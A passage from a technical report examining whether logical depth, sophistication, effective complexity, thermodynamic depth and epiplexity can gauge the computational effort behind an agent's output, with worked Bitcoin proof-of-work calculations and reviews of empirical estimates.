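Bennett's comparison of the significance level to a statistical test is exact if a program chosen by coin tossing produced the object x (derived here). By Bayes's rule, the probability that such a program finished within t steps, given that it produced x, is Pₜ(x)/P(x). If x is deeper than t at significance level s = 100, the odds against the program having finished within t steps are therefore more than 10³⁰ to 1.

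Bennett justifies the starting assumption by treating all the computations that produce x as a "fairly-weighted microcosm" of the ways in which x could have arisen. That may be reasonable for a fossil, but an agent is not a random program. Its operator may have given it a hint, and its designers may have trained it for this kind of task. If the examiner allows for this by counting the agent's program and hints in |q|, the odds against a fast origin shrink to about 2 to the power (s − |q| − c). An s of 100 is then far too small to rule out quick work by an agent whose program and hints total thousands of bits, unless the baseline includes those bits.

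The odds also concern the time taken by the computation as a whole. They say nothing about which agent performed it, or when.

### Thermodynamic depth

The physicists Seth Lloyd and Heinz Pagels proposed a different measure, thermodynamic depth, in 1988. It depends on how improbable the path was by which a system reached its present state, and is large when the process selected that path from many alternatives. Bennett, comparing it with his own measure, said that thermodynamic depth is a property of a system's history and not just of its state. As he understood the definition, an igneous rock has a large thermodynamic depth because its formation dissipated a lot of energy. Its logical depth is small because a short computation can bypass most of that history.

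Two identical files can have different thermodynamic depths if their authors produced them in different ways, so thermodynamic depth is a process-based measure. It could count work that left no trace in the result, but an examiner would need a record of the process, which result-based measures are meant to make unnecessary.

Even with a record, thermodynamic depth may not be well defined. James Crutchfield and Cosma Shalizi objected in 1999 that it depends on how one divides the system's history into large-scale states, and that Lloyd and Pagels had given no rule for choosing them. They also argued that it measures randomness in the history, not structure. For an agent, a log of every processor instruction could give a very different figure from a log of completed subtasks (derived here). Logical depth also depends on an arbitrary choice, that of the reference machine, but an examiner can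 make it once for all objects.

### A worked example: proof of work

Bennett points out that an upper bound on depth is usually easier to establish than a lower bound. Anyone who knows the cause of a result can simulate it, count the steps and apply the slow growth law. Proving that the result is deep requires showing that no equally simple cause could have produced it faster. An examiner who has only an agent's output needs this harder proof.

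Bitcoin is an unusually clear case because its designers wanted results that would demonstrate effort. The calculation below is original to this report.

Bitcoin groups transactions into blocks, each with a 640-bit header. A hash function turns the header into a 256-bit number that looks random, and the network accepts the block only if this number is below a target. Nobody knows a much better way to find a suitable header than to keep changing it and trying again, which is what computers called miners do. The expected number of attempts per block is about 2³² times a published figure called the difficulty. In early 2026 the difficulty was around 1.4 × 10¹⁴, which gives about 6 × 10²³ attempts, or 2⁷⁹. The difficulty changes roughly every two weeks, so this example keeps it fixed at that level.

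A valid header has about 79 bits of redundancy that a search can exploit. If 79 of the bits that miners vary are removed, a program can recover them by trying all 2⁷⁹ combinations and checking the hash of each. Perhaps one wrong combination will also pass, so the program needs a bit or two more to identify the right one. The description is then about 79 bits shorter, but recovering the header from it takes about 2⁷⁹ hashes.

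For a single header, this saving is too small. The program also has to contain the hash function and the search routine, which might take 4,000 bits on the reference machine (an assumed figure). Adding that much code to save 79 bits makes the description longer than the header, so the shortest program probably prints the 640 bits directly, and the header is shallow. Supplying the hash function in the baseline would help, but the significance level could still be no higher than about 79.

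A single header is also weak evidence because miners are sometimes lucky. About one time in ten, they find a header with less than a tenth of the expected work. Over 1,000 headers, luck mostly averages out, and the total work is usually within a few per cent of the expected figure.

In a chain, the program pays for the hash function once and saves 79 bits on every header. It breaks even at 51 headers, where the saving is 4,029 bits. (Each header also contains the hash of the one before, which adds redundancy. But a program can recompute that hash quickly, so it contributes nothing to depth. It does make the full charge of 4,000 bits cautious, since even a fast program for a long chain would include the hash function to save space.)

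The number of hashes that a chain requires depends on s, because extra bits in the program can serve as hints. Each hint bit halves the search for one header. Spreading s bits evenly over the n headers saves the most hashes, reducing the total from n × 2⁷⁹ to about n × 2^(79 − s/n). The table uses s = 3,000, in line with Bennett's figure of a few thousand bits for overheads.

| Headers | Expected hashes by miners | Bits saved, less 4,000 | Hashes required at s = 3,000 |
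|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 × 10²³ | None | None, since a program can print the header |
| 100 | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 3,900 | 5.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1,000 | 6.0 × 10²⁶ | 75,000 | 7.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 10,000 | 6.0 × 10²⁷ | 786,000 | 4.9 × 10²⁷ |

With 100 headers, a program has room for 30 hint bits per header, which cuts the required work by a factor of about a billion. With 1,000 headers, roughly a week of Bitcoin blocks, it has room for only 3 bits per header, and the chain still requires an eighth of the work miners would expect to do. With 10,000, the proportion rises to about four fifths. So a long chain requires more work than a short one, and the required work is a much closer estimate of the work that went into making it.

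All the non-trivial figures in the last column assume that no program of comparable length can produce the same headers with substantially less computation. Decades of work on hash functions make this plausible, but nobody has proved it. A general proof that such searches are hard would settle the P = NP question, because checking a header is quick.

If someone discovered a short method for finding each header in the time it takes to compute 2⁴⁰ hashes, the depth of a 1,000-header chain would be at most the time for about 10¹⁵ hashes, even if miners had performed 6 × 10²⁶ to make it. The slow growth law would still hold, and depth would still be a lower limit on the miners' effort, but the examiner's estimate of that limit, 7.6 × 10²⁵ hashes, would have been too high by a factor of roughly 70 billion or more.

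## Do sophistication and effective complexity measure effort?

Sophistication and effective complexity are poor measures of the effort behind an agent's output. Each is the length in bits of a description of an object's regularities, leaving out whatever counts as random detail, whereas logical depth is a number of computation steps. Like depth, both are low for a million zeros and for a million coin flips, but the theorems that connect them with depth imply that they barely change with any amount of computation an agent could actually perform.

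### Two-part descriptions

Suppose someone tosses a biased coin a million times and gets 900,137 heads. Recording every toss separately takes a million bits, but a two-part description can be less than half as long (the figures in this example are derived here). The first part, the model, gives the number of tosses and the number of heads, which is all the tosses reveal about the coin's bias. This takes about 40 bits. The second part, the remaining data, gives the sequence's position in an ordered list of all the sequences with that many tosses and heads. There are roughly 2⁴⁶⁹⁰⁰⁰ of them, so the position takes about 469,000 bits.

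Other models are possible for the same sequence. The table leaves out constants.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits to pick out the sequence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sequences of a million tosses | 20 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,020 |
| Sequences with exactly 900,137 heads | 40 | 469,000 | 469,040 |
| This sequence alone | About 469,000 | 0 | About 469,000 |

A model that allows every sequence doesn't capture the bias, so the total description is far too long. The total is short if the model contains only this sequence, but then the model includes the random outcome of every toss as structure. In 1974 Kolmogorov proposed considering only the two-part descriptions that are about as short as the shortest program, and choosing the one with the smallest model, which here is the 40-bit model.

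The split is meant to match what scientists do with data. Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* gives the example of a series of observations of heavenly bodies. The model contains the laws of gravity and their parameter settings, and the remaining data record the measurement errors.

### Sophistication

Moshe Koppel, a computer scientist, gave the name sophistication to the size of the smallest adequate model in the late 1980s. He wrote of a random string, as Semenov and colleagues quote him, that "though its complexity is high, its sophistication is low", because there is no structure to describe. Koppel worked with infinite sequences. Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow later gave a simpler definition for finite strings, as did Ming Li and Paul Vitányi independently:

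sophₛ(x) = min{|p| : p halts on every input, U(p, d) = x for some d, and |p| + |d| ≤ K(x) + s}.

The program p is the model, d is the data that pick out x, and s is the number of bits of slack. Kolmogorov's own models were finite sets, as in the coin example. If S is a set containing x and |S| is the number of its members, the finite-set version is

min{K(S) : x ∈ S and K(S) + log |S| ≤ K(x) + s}.

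These versions give nearly the same values. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* bounds the difference by a constant multiple of log |x| bits, in both the value and the slack. The same bound holds when the models are probability distributions.

The definition requires p to halt on every input, which makes p a total function. Without this requirement the definition would be useless, because the reference machine could itself serve as a model. The model would be the fixed instruction "run the program that follows", and the data would be the shortest program for x. Together they would be only a constant longer than K(x), so every object would have a sophistication of a few bits. The requirement excludes the reference machine because some programs run forever on it. Vitányi argues that, with this requirement, the split between structure and noise is real, since models as different as finite sets,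 probability distributions and total functions give almost the same amount of structure.

Sophistication can be high in principle. Vitányi proves that for every length n, some string has sophistication of at least about n − log n − 2 log log n. For a million-bit string, that leaves only about 30 bits, plus a constant, that could count as noise. Kolmogorov doubted that such strings occur in nature. According to *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, they share a lot of information with the halting problem, the question of which programs eventually stop, and researchers believe that statistical experiments are unlikely to produce them.

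Sophistication can also depend heavily on the slack s. Antunes, Bauwens, Souto and Teixeira prove in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* that for some strings, increasing s by a multiple of log s cuts the sophistication by at least three quarters of the string's length. Antunes and Fortnow had expected this kind of problem and proposed coarse sophistication, which lets s vary, adds it to the size of the model as a penalty, and takes the smallest total.

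Coarse sophistication has a similar weakness, because slight changes in the weight of the penalty can have drastic effects. Suppose a 10,000-bit model of some string needs no slack, while a 100-bit model needs 9,900 bits of slack, so both total 10,000 bits (an example derived here). If each bit of slack counts as 0.99 of a bit, the 100-bit model has the lower total, but if it counts as 1.01 bits, the 10,000-bit model does.

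### Effective complexity

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd reached a similar idea using probability. They imagined a scientist who has a single piece of data x and wants a theory of the process that produced it. They treated a theory as an ensemble, meaning a probability distribution over possible strings. A good theory should be simple, but it should also concentrate its probability on relatively few possibilities. A theory that gives equal probability to a billion different kinds of universe might be very short, but it would explain little about this one.

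Gell-Mann and Lloyd combined these requirements by adding the complexity of the ensemble E to its entropy H(E), a measure in bits of how uncertain the outcome remains once the theory is known. The sum, K(E) + H(E), is the total information. Their idea left several details open, and Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, turned it into a precise definition with two tolerances, δ and Δ. An ensemble is a good theory of x if

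- x is a typical outcome, meaning that its probability under E is at least 2 to the power −H(E)(1 + δ), and
- the total information is at most K(x) + Δ.

The effective complexity of x is the smallest K(E) among the good theories.

For the biased coin, E could be a million independent tosses with a 0.900137 chance of heads. Its entropy H(E) is about 469,000 bits, and the probability of the actual sequence is exactly 2^−H(E), so the sequence is typical. The effective complexity is therefore at most the 40 or so bits needed to state the length and the bias, provided Δ is large enough to cover the constants (derived here).

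A short program can specify every probability in an ensemble even when no program can compute the ensemble's entropy. Ay and colleagues therefore define a theory's complexity as the length of a program that supplies both the probabilities and the entropy.

Incompressible strings are provably effectively simple. If x is an incompressible string of n bits, the ensemble that gives every n-bit string the same probability is a good theory of x, and describing that ensemble requires only n. The effective complexity of x is therefore at most log n plus a term of order log log n. For a million fair coin flips, that is about 20 bits plus the smaller term, although K(x) is about a million bits. Padding an agent's output with noise therefore adds almost nothing to its effective complexity, whereas it does raise K, which is a serious weakness of K as a measure of effort.

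Ay and colleagues also prove that for every n, some n-bit string has an effective complexity of at least (1 − δ)n, apart from logarithmic terms and constants. The proof uses strings that are exceptional members of every simple set that contains them.

### A threshold between ordinary and astronomical depth

The main result of Ay and colleagues is that a string with high enough effective complexity is also logically deep. Let m be the length of the shortest program for x. If the effective complexity of x exceeds K(m) by more than certain overheads, then the depth of x exceeds f(m) steps for any increasing computable function f that has a short description, such as 2ᵐ or a tower of powers m levels high. They use the near-shortest version of depth and a form of complexity that differs from K by at most a logarithmic term.

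K(m) is small. If the shortest program for x has a million bits, m takes about 20 bits to write down, and K(m) is at most slightly more than that plus a constant. So an object needs only a few dozen bits of effective complexity, on top of the overheads, to have astronomical depth. Below that threshold, its depth may be large or small. Ay and colleagues compare the change to a phase transition, such as water freezing.

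The proof starts from the assumption that some program close to the shortest possible length produces x within a reasonable time limit. The strings that programs no longer than this one produce within that limit form a collection that takes little information to describe, because the description needs only the maximum length and the time limit. The collection contains x, and picking x out of it takes about as many bits as the fast program contains. An ensemble that treats all members of the collection as equally likely is therefore a good and very simple theory of x. So x has low effective complexity, which means that a string with high effective complexity can't have such a program.

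The theorem applies only to strings that Ay and colleagues call well-behaved, a technical condition that most strings meet. The tolerance Δ must also exceed the depth's significance level plus overheads.

The implication in the other direction is more relevant to agents (derived here). Suppose f(m) = 2ᵐ and an agent produces a well-behaved design file whose shortest program has 100,000 bits. The file's effective complexity is then at most about 17 bits, plus a few more and the overheads, unless its depth exceeds 2 to the power 100,000 steps. This limit is the same whether the design took a minute or a century to compute.

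### Sophistication and the Busy Beaver function

The corresponding theorem for sophistication goes further, because it limits the difference in both directions. Koppel had already shown that depth and sophistication are equivalent for infinite sequences, using a definition of depth that involves total functions. For finite strings, Antunes, Bauwens, Souto and Teixeira first convert depth to the Busy Beaver scale described earlier, on which a running time counts as the complexity of the simplest number at least that large. If Bₛ(x) is the Busy Beaver depth of x, there is a constant e such that, for all but very short strings,

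Bₛ₊ₘ(x) ≤ sophₛ(x) + m and sophₛ₊ₘ(x) ≤ Bₛ(x) + m, where m is now e log |x|.

Sophistication and Busy Beaver depth are thus the same up to a logarithmic margin in the value and in the slack.

The argument for the inequality on the left relies on models being total functions. Suppose a model p and data d form a near-shortest two-part description of x. Since p halts on every input, a program only slightly longer than p can run it on all inputs of the same length as d and find the longest running time. That time therefore has a complexity of about |p|. Running p on d takes no longer than this, and p and d together make a near-shortest program for x, so the Busy Beaver depth of x is at most about |p|.

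To prove the other inequality, let k be the length of a near-shortest program for x, and let b be the Busy Beaver depth of x. We run all k-bit programs, list their outputs in order of running time, and insert a divider whenever a b-bit program halts. There are at most 2ᵇ dividers, and x appears before the last one. The block of outputs between the dividers on either side of x can serve as a model, and identifying it takes about b bits. If the block is large, giving the position of x within it takes more bits, but there can't be many blocks of that size, so identifying the block takes fewer. The total therefore stays close to k.

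The same paper shows that no constant margin would work in place of the logarithmic one, because some strings have a Busy Beaver depth close to their full length but a small sophistication.

The Busy Beaver scale, as noted earlier, barely distinguishes an hour's computation from 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and a million years at a billion steps a second is fewer than 2⁷⁵ steps. The theorem's margin blurs the difference further, since for a million-bit string it is 20 times e bits, where e is a constant not calculated in the paper. Sophistication therefore can't reliably separate an hour of work from a million years (derived here).

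A high value wouldn't be evidence of hard work either. If the sophistication of an output exceeded the margin by 10,000 bits, its depth would be greater than the running time of every halting program shorter than about 10,000 bits. Short programs can run for 2ⁿ steps or for a tower of powers, so a computation that long is far beyond any physical computer. An examiner who could somehow confirm such a value would have to conclude that, barring extraordinary luck, no feasible computation from shallow materials had produced the output (derived here).

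### Which regularities matter?

The philosopher James McAllister argued in 2003 that an object has no single effective complexity. He held that the value for a set of scientific data depends on what the investigators are interested in. He also held that the value for a string of digits alone is close to zero, equal to the string's full algorithmic complexity, or arbitrary, depending on the rule used to pick out the regular part.

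Ay and colleagues partly accept that an investigator's interests matter. Following Gell-Mann and Lloyd, they allow the investigator to consider only theories that account for particular features. In their example, a scientist wants a theory of the present state of the universe to explain why the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, is about 1/137. That scientist counts the constant among the regularities, so the universe has a higher effective complexity for them than for a colleague who regards the constant as an accident. Such a restriction can raise the effective complexity but never lower it.

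The same choice arises when engineers compress sound. Vitányi notes that the usual methods discard frequencies that people can't hear, and that the rule for scoring errors determines which parts of the data count as relevant. An agent that produced a recording might get different values from two examiners if one ignored the inaudible part and the other kept it (derived here).

One reply to McAllister is that the basic definition doesn't require anyone to decide what matters, because it uses the simplest good theory. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had a similar motive when he looked for a quantity that would rise and then fall as milk mixes into a cup of coffee. One option is to blur the picture and take the Kolmogorov complexity of the blurred version, but someone has to decide how to blur it. Aaronson concedes in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* that this would be perfectly reasonable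 and might make the rise and fall easier to prove. He attributes his preference for sophistication to a mathematician's instinct to work in the most general setting.

However, the threshold theorem shows that under the general definition, with no restrictions and enough slack, the simplest good theory of any well-behaved object of feasible depth is at most a few dozen bits plus overheads. That is close to McAllister's "near zero" case. Restrictions can make the value larger, but it then depends on what the examiner chose to restrict (derived here).

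### Two problems for sophistication

In *The problem of Sophistication*, Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans use "sophistication" as a general name for all these measures, including effective complexity, and claim to have found serious problems with every version published by 2015. They ask for a measure that captures structure, has no upper limit and, like K, changes by at most a constant when the reference machine changes.

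A model underfits when it contains too little of an object's structure. Requiring models to be total was supposed to prevent this by excluding the reference machine. Bloem and colleagues point out that a version of the reference machine with a time limit is total. They set the limit with the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the machine would finish any program whose running time isn't absurdly long. This one model, of fixed size, works for practically every object of interest, and on some reference machines it is always the model that determines the sophistication. A film's dialogue, landscapes and plot twists would all go into the data part. Only information so deep that unpacking it would probably take longer than the lifetime of the universe would raise the sophistication.

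The collection of strings in the proof by Ay and colleagues plays much the same role, since it contains everything that programs of a given length can produce within a time limit. Vitányi's finding that different kinds of model agree is therefore weaker support than it appears. Sets, distributions and total functions can all include a time-limited version of the reference machine, so they could agree because they all put ordinary structure in the data part (derived here).

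Overfitting is the opposite problem. The definition allows only descriptions within a fixed number of bits of the shortest. Changing the reference machine changes the sizes of models by a constant, and even a small change can push a model over the limit. Bloem and colleagues show that on some reference machines, the description whose model contains only x is shorter than every other description by a chosen constant. On those machines, the whole object counts as structure, and its sophistication equals K(x).

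The biased coin shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the slack is 100 bits and the reference machine adds 1,000 bits to every model except those that contain a single sequence. The 40-bit model now gives a total of about 470,000 bits, which is too long to qualify, but the model containing only the actual sequence still qualifies at about 469,000 bits. Sophistication therefore rises from about 40 bits to about 469,000 bits, though the tosses are the same (derived here).

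More slack would restore the 40-bit model, but thousands of bits of slack would probably also admit the time-limited reference machine. Most of the structure in richer objects would then be counted in the data part. The value depends on the machine when there is too little slack, and is small for everything an agent could feasibly compute when there is plenty (derived here). Versions that limit the time a model may use, such as time-bounded sophistication and epiplexity, are meant to measure ordinary structure instead. The next section discusses whether anyone can estimate them.

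In *Two problems for sophistication* (2015), Bloem and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to quantify sophistication objectively. Their argument that no future definition will work is informal, and they say they would be happy to be proved wrong. They still regard the link between sophistication and depth as one of the field's interesting results.

### Structure in bits, work in steps

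The table gives rough values of sophistication and logical depth for several objects, omitting constants. The values are derived here, except for the limit in the last row, which follows from Vitányi's theorem.

| Object | Sophistication | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | At most 20 bits | Printing time |
| A million fair coin flips | At most 20 bits | Printing time |
| The biased coin sequence | At most 40 bits | A quick calculation |
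| A million digits of pi | At most 20 bits | At most seconds of computing |
| A chain of 10,000 Bitcoin headers | At most 4,000 bits | About 4.9 × 10²⁷ hashes, if no shortcut exists |
| The most sophisticated million-bit strings | At least 999,970 bits | Beyond any feasible computation |

The Bitcoin chain is the clearest case of an output that takes a lot of work to produce but has little structure. Its model is the set of all valid chains of that length. Describing the set requires the hash function, the target and the number of headers, which fit into the 4,000 bits assumed earlier for the hash function and the search routine. The rest of the chain counts as data. If the network made the target a thousand times harder to hit, each header would take a thousand times as much work, and the depth of a long chain would rise by about the same factor. Its sophistication would still be at most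 4,000 bits, because the new target takes no more bits to write down than the old one.

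## Can any of these quantities be estimated for real objects?

No program can compute logical depth or sophistication for every object, and the practical substitutes don't measure computational effort. For some files, an examiner can still argue that producing them required at least a certain amount of computation, but only by assuming that no faster method exists.

### Why depth is uncomputable

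No program can compute depth, because it could then be used to find K(x) to within s bits, which no program can do. The method is similar to the earlier argument about sudden falls in depth. If the program outputs t as the near-shortest depth of x at significance level s, we can run every program up to roughly the length of x for t steps. The shortest one that outputs x has a length between K(x) and K(x) + s.

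Another program could use this method to search for a complicated string. It sets s to 100, goes through all strings in order, and prints the first whose noted length exceeds 10,100 bits. That string's complexity must be more than 10,000 bits. But if the search program is 5,000 bits long, anything it prints has a complexity of at most 5,000 bits, which is a contradiction. If the search program is longer, a higher threshold gives the same contradiction, since even a threshold of a billion takes only 30 bits to write down. So the program that computed depth can't exist.

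### Upper and lower limits

An examiner may only need to bound the depth of one file, x. If a program p outputs x in an hour and is at most s bits longer than the shortest program for x, then the depth of x at significance level s is at most an hour. To use this bound at s = 100, the examiner must show that no program for x is more than 100 bits shorter than p.

For most programs p of practical size, nobody can show that p is close to the shortest program for its output x. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that Chaitin published in 1974, by which every formal proof system has a constant L such that the system contains no proof that any particular string has a complexity above L. On typical reference machines, L is no more than a few thousand bits. Suppose L is 3,000 and p has 50,000 bits. Proving that p is within 100 bits of the shortest program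 for x would mean proving that K(x) is at least 49,900, which the theorem rules out. The incompressibility version of depth has the same problem, because the examiner would have to prove that K(p) is at least 49,900 (both applications are derived here).

The theorem also implies that nobody can prove a particular object's sophistication is much above L, because an object's sophistication exceeds its complexity by at most a constant.

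An examiner can, however, in principle prove lower limits on depth by exhaustive search (derived here). Suppose the shortest known program for x has u bits. K(x) is then at most u, so every near-shortest program has at most u + s bits. The examiner runs all programs of up to that length for t steps. If none of them outputs x, the depth of x is greater than t. If one does, the examiner can look for a shorter description of x and try again, and if the depth is greater than t, the search will eventually succeed.

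That is encouraging, since an examiner who wants to infer effort needs a lower limit. But for u = 4,000 and s = 100, the search covers about 2⁴¹⁰¹ programs, so in practice the examiner has to rely instead on a conjecture that no short, fast program exists, as in the Bitcoin example.

### Timing decompression

A compressed file is a short description of the original, and decompressing it takes a measurable amount of time. In *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results*, Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2015) describe decompression time as a practical approximation to depth. They acknowledge that nobody knows, or can know in general, how far a compressor falls short of perfect compression. The significance level of such an estimate is therefore also unknown.

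Hector Zenil and two colleagues had earlier classified images by a method inspired by logical depth. Decompression time may be good enough for the modest aim of ranking pictures if it separates detailed scenes from blank ones and from noise, but it is a much poorer guide to the computation that produced a file.

The compressor's design largely determines the result (derived here). The method used in ordinary zip and PNG files encodes data as symbols and instructions to copy earlier stretches. Its decoder, designed to open files quickly, does a roughly fixed amount of work for each byte of output, so two files of the same size take broadly similar times to unpack, whatever produced them. A chain of 1,000 Bitcoin headers takes up 80,000 bytes and unpacks almost instantly, although by the earlier estimate it takes 7.6 × 10²⁵ hashes to produce.

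### Running every small machine

For very short strings, researchers can look for the smallest programs directly. In *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012), Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues did this with Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on a tape. There are about 26.6 trillion such machines with five internal states and two symbols. After removing mirror images and some machines that obviously never halt, they ran a random sample of about 2.8 trillion machines on a blank tape.

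The sample produced 99,584 different strings. For each string, the researchers found the machines that printed it using the fewest instructions, and took the shortest running time among those machines as the string's depth. They estimated K separately, from how often the machines produced each string.

The two estimates had a correlation of 0.41, but longer strings tend to score higher on both. When the researchers controlled for length, the correlation was −0.06. They conclude that depth and K measure different things, as the theory predicts.

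However, the depth figures are hard to interpret. One of the deepest strings in the sample is "10" repeated twenty times and followed by a 1. The machine that prints it takes 441 steps, and only 710 other strings take at least as many. Yet a simple loop can print a repeating pattern, so by Bennett's reasoning this string should be shallow, like the million zeros. Its long running time may reflect the difficulty of counting to twenty with five states more than any property of the string (derived here).

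The researchers also stopped every machine after 500 steps, so no string in the study could score above 500. When they ran 12.3 billion random machines for up to 5,000 steps, they found only 50 that halted between 500 and 5,000. This result supports their estimates of K, which depend on frequencies, more than their estimates of depth, which depend on unusually long computations. One known five-state machine, for example, runs for 47,176,870 steps before halting.

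They also did not use the significance level. Strings this short have too little redundancy to be deep at any significance level large enough to outweigh the choice of machine.

### Ants, flies and rats

Zenil and colleagues applied the same sample of machines to animal behaviour, hoping that depth would show the "computational effort" an animal may put into behaving in a particular way. This is a published use of depth to infer an agent's effort from its output, an exception to the first section's statement that no such use appeared to exist.

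Zenil and colleagues' first case was a study of ants. Scouts found food in a maze of left and right turns and then passed the route on to other ants. Passing it on took between 69 and 220 seconds on average, depending on the route. Zenil and colleagues report that this time had a correlation of 0.75 with the route's estimated depth and 0.82 with its estimated K.

In the published table, all routes of the same length have the same estimated depth. For example, the routes 000000 and 001000 both have an estimated depth of 7, though ants took 88 seconds to communicate one and 220 to communicate the other. The correlation between depth and communication time therefore shows only that longer routes tended to take longer to communicate (derived here). Recalculating the correlation from the table also gives about 0.64, not the reported 0.75.

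Researchers have also estimated the logical depth of the sequences of left and right turns that tethered flies made in a flight simulator over periods of up to 30 minutes. Flies in a featureless arena had the highest median depth, which the researchers suggest reflects more calculation. Their method for long sequences adds up values for short pieces, so it would miss any computation that shows only in how distant parts of a sequence fit together, such as in a long chain of Bitcoin headers or the digits of pi (derived here).

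The rats in the third case had to avoid the hole that a computer program predicted they would choose. Their estimated depth was lower against the most sophisticated program than against the one before it, which the researchers take as a sign that the rats had switched to choosing randomly. But the researchers think the rats were probably keeping track of their recent moves to look random. If so, the rats were making an effort that the lower estimate didn't reflect.

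### Differences between compressed sizes

Logical depth counts steps, but an examiner could instead count the extra bits a fast program needs compared with the shortest one. This difference, Kᵗ(x) − K(x), is the computational depth defined earlier, which Antunes, Lance Fortnow, Dieter van Melkebeek and N. V. Vinodchandran studied as a measure in its own right.

Subtracting one compressed size from another is an unreliable way to estimate the gap between Kᵗ(x) and K(x) (derived here). Suppose a fast compressor reduces a file to 1,000,000 bits and a slow one reduces it to 600,000. The first figure is an upper limit on Kᵗ(x), and the second on K(x). The difference between two upper limits is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true gap. The 400,000 bits might reflect real depth, or there might be a fast program of 600,100 bits that the fast compressor failed to find.

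In 2014, Aaronson, the physicist Sean Carroll and Lauren Ouellette tried the blurring approach mentioned earlier on a simulation of cream and coffee particles on a two-dimensional grid. They averaged the picture over small areas and compressed the result. When the particles interacted, the compressed size rose as tendrils of cream formed, then fell as the liquids mixed. Its peak was comparable to the width of the cup. They proved that the compressed size never became large when the particles moved independently.

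This makes sense as a measure of visible structure, but not of effort. The simulation takes more steps the longer it runs, yet the compressed size falls later in the run. A computer that ran the whole simulation and kept only the final, uniform picture would do the most work but get a low score (derived here).

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues wanted to measure the structure that a learner with limited computing power can find in data. They prove that sophistication with a time limit, which replaces K(x) in the definition with Kᵗ(x), is below a fixed constant for every string, so it is useless for this purpose.

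The proof uses a small model that runs its input as a program for a limited time and prints 0 if the program hasn't finished. Bloem and colleagues' objection to ordinary sophistication uses the same device, but here the time limit need not be absurdly long. For any string x, the data part can be the shortest program that produces x within the limit. The model and data together are then longer than Kᵗ(x) only by the length of the model. If the slack is at least that large, the model qualifies, and all the structure of x goes into the data.

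Epiplexity avoids the problem by requiring more of the model. It applies to a random source of data X, and not to a single string. A model P must be able to produce samples and to calculate the probability of any given outcome, both within a time limit T. The best model P* is the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the model in bits and the other term is the average number of bits needed to specify an outcome once the model is known. The epiplexity of X is |P*|. The other term, calculated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, which counts whatever looks random to an observer with that much time.

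The small model from the proof no longer helps, because to calculate the probability of x it would have to work out which programs produce x, and that usually takes too long (derived here). A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret seed into a long string that looks random. A million-bit string generated from a 256-bit seed has a small Kᵗ once t is long enough to run the generator, but Finzi and colleagues prove that, if the generator is secure, such strings have almost maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

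### Estimating epiplexity from training

Searching through all possible models is impractical, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks instead. During training, a network predicts each new piece of data before learning from it, and its loss is the number of bits needed to correct the prediction. The simpler of their two estimates is the area between the loss curve and its final level.

Suppose the loss falls steadily from 4 bits per token to 3 over the first billion tokens and then stays level. The area between the loss curve and its final level is half a billion bits, or about 62 megabytes (this report's own example). Random data would give almost nothing, because the loss never falls. Very simple data would also give little, because the loss falls at once and then stays level.

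This estimate isn't rigorous because it subtracts one upper limit from another, as when comparing two compressed sizes, and a program of the estimated length isn't guaranteed to run within the time limit. The more careful method trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and adds up the bits needed to describe those samples to the student. This gives an explicit description of the trained student with a known running time, but takes two to ten times as long as the simpler estimate. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger, although the two rank datasets similarly.

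In one experiment, researchers trained networks to predict the outcome of cellular automata, rows of cells that change repeatedly according to a fixed rule. Each example had 64 cells and ran for 48 steps, and each dataset contained 100 million tokens.

| Rule | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Cell updates per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, which gives periodic patterns | Low | Low | 3,072 |
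| 30, which gives chaotic patterns | High | Low | 3,072 |
| 54, which gives a mixture of order and disorder | Medium | High | 3,072 |

The last column is derived here. Generating an example took the same number of updates under every rule, but epiplexity was high for only one rule. Finzi and colleagues also note that the same amount of computing can produce very different results.

They also compared natural data, using networks of up to 160 million parameters and a limit of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. For 5 billion tokens of each kind (1 billion, according to the figure's caption), web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99 per cent of the information in the images counted as random. Language also had the most epiplexity when they extrapolated to a trillion tokens and 10²⁵ operations using published scaling laws. Under the same laws,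 the epiplexity of a dataset with 𝒟 tokens approaches a limit proportional to 𝒟 to the power 1 − β as computing power grows, where β describes how quickly loss falls with more data. With β at 0.3, ten times as much data would have about five times the epiplexity (derived here).

The chess games give another reason not to treat epiplexity as effort. Finzi and colleagues wrote out each game in two ways, with the final position either after the moves or before them. The players' effort was the same either way, but epiplexity was higher when the position came first, probably because the network had to learn more about the board to work out the moves that led to it.

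Epiplexity also depends on how much computing power the observer has, but more power doesn't always raise it. In a further test with rule 54, networks with limited computing power learned increasingly elaborate shortcuts, and the estimate rose. Above a certain level of computing power, a network that could apply the rule step by step did better, and the estimate fell sharply because the rule is much simpler than the shortcuts.

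Epiplexity measures how much a learner could absorb from a body of data. That makes it useful for choosing training data, and Finzi and colleagues found that one successful data selection method had increased it. An auditor would have a further difficulty, since the agent may have produced only one proof or design. A single file rarely contains enough examples to train a network, so the auditor would have to decide what larger collection it came from (derived here).

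### Counting inference steps

If an agent's output is a conclusion, an examiner could count the steps needed to derive it from known facts. *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric* gives each stored fact a depth of 0 and every other statement a depth one greater than that of its deepest immediate premise. Unlike logical depth, this depth is computable, because the framework fixes a standard derivation for each statement in advance. The value could therefore be too high if a shorter derivation exists.

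The proof that derivation depth agrees with conditional logical depth, with the stored facts as the baseline, makes three main assumptions:

- Writing the derivation out as a sequence takes a number of steps proportional to its depth, which may fail for proofs with many parallel branches.
- A computer can check and replay a proof in a fixed time per step.
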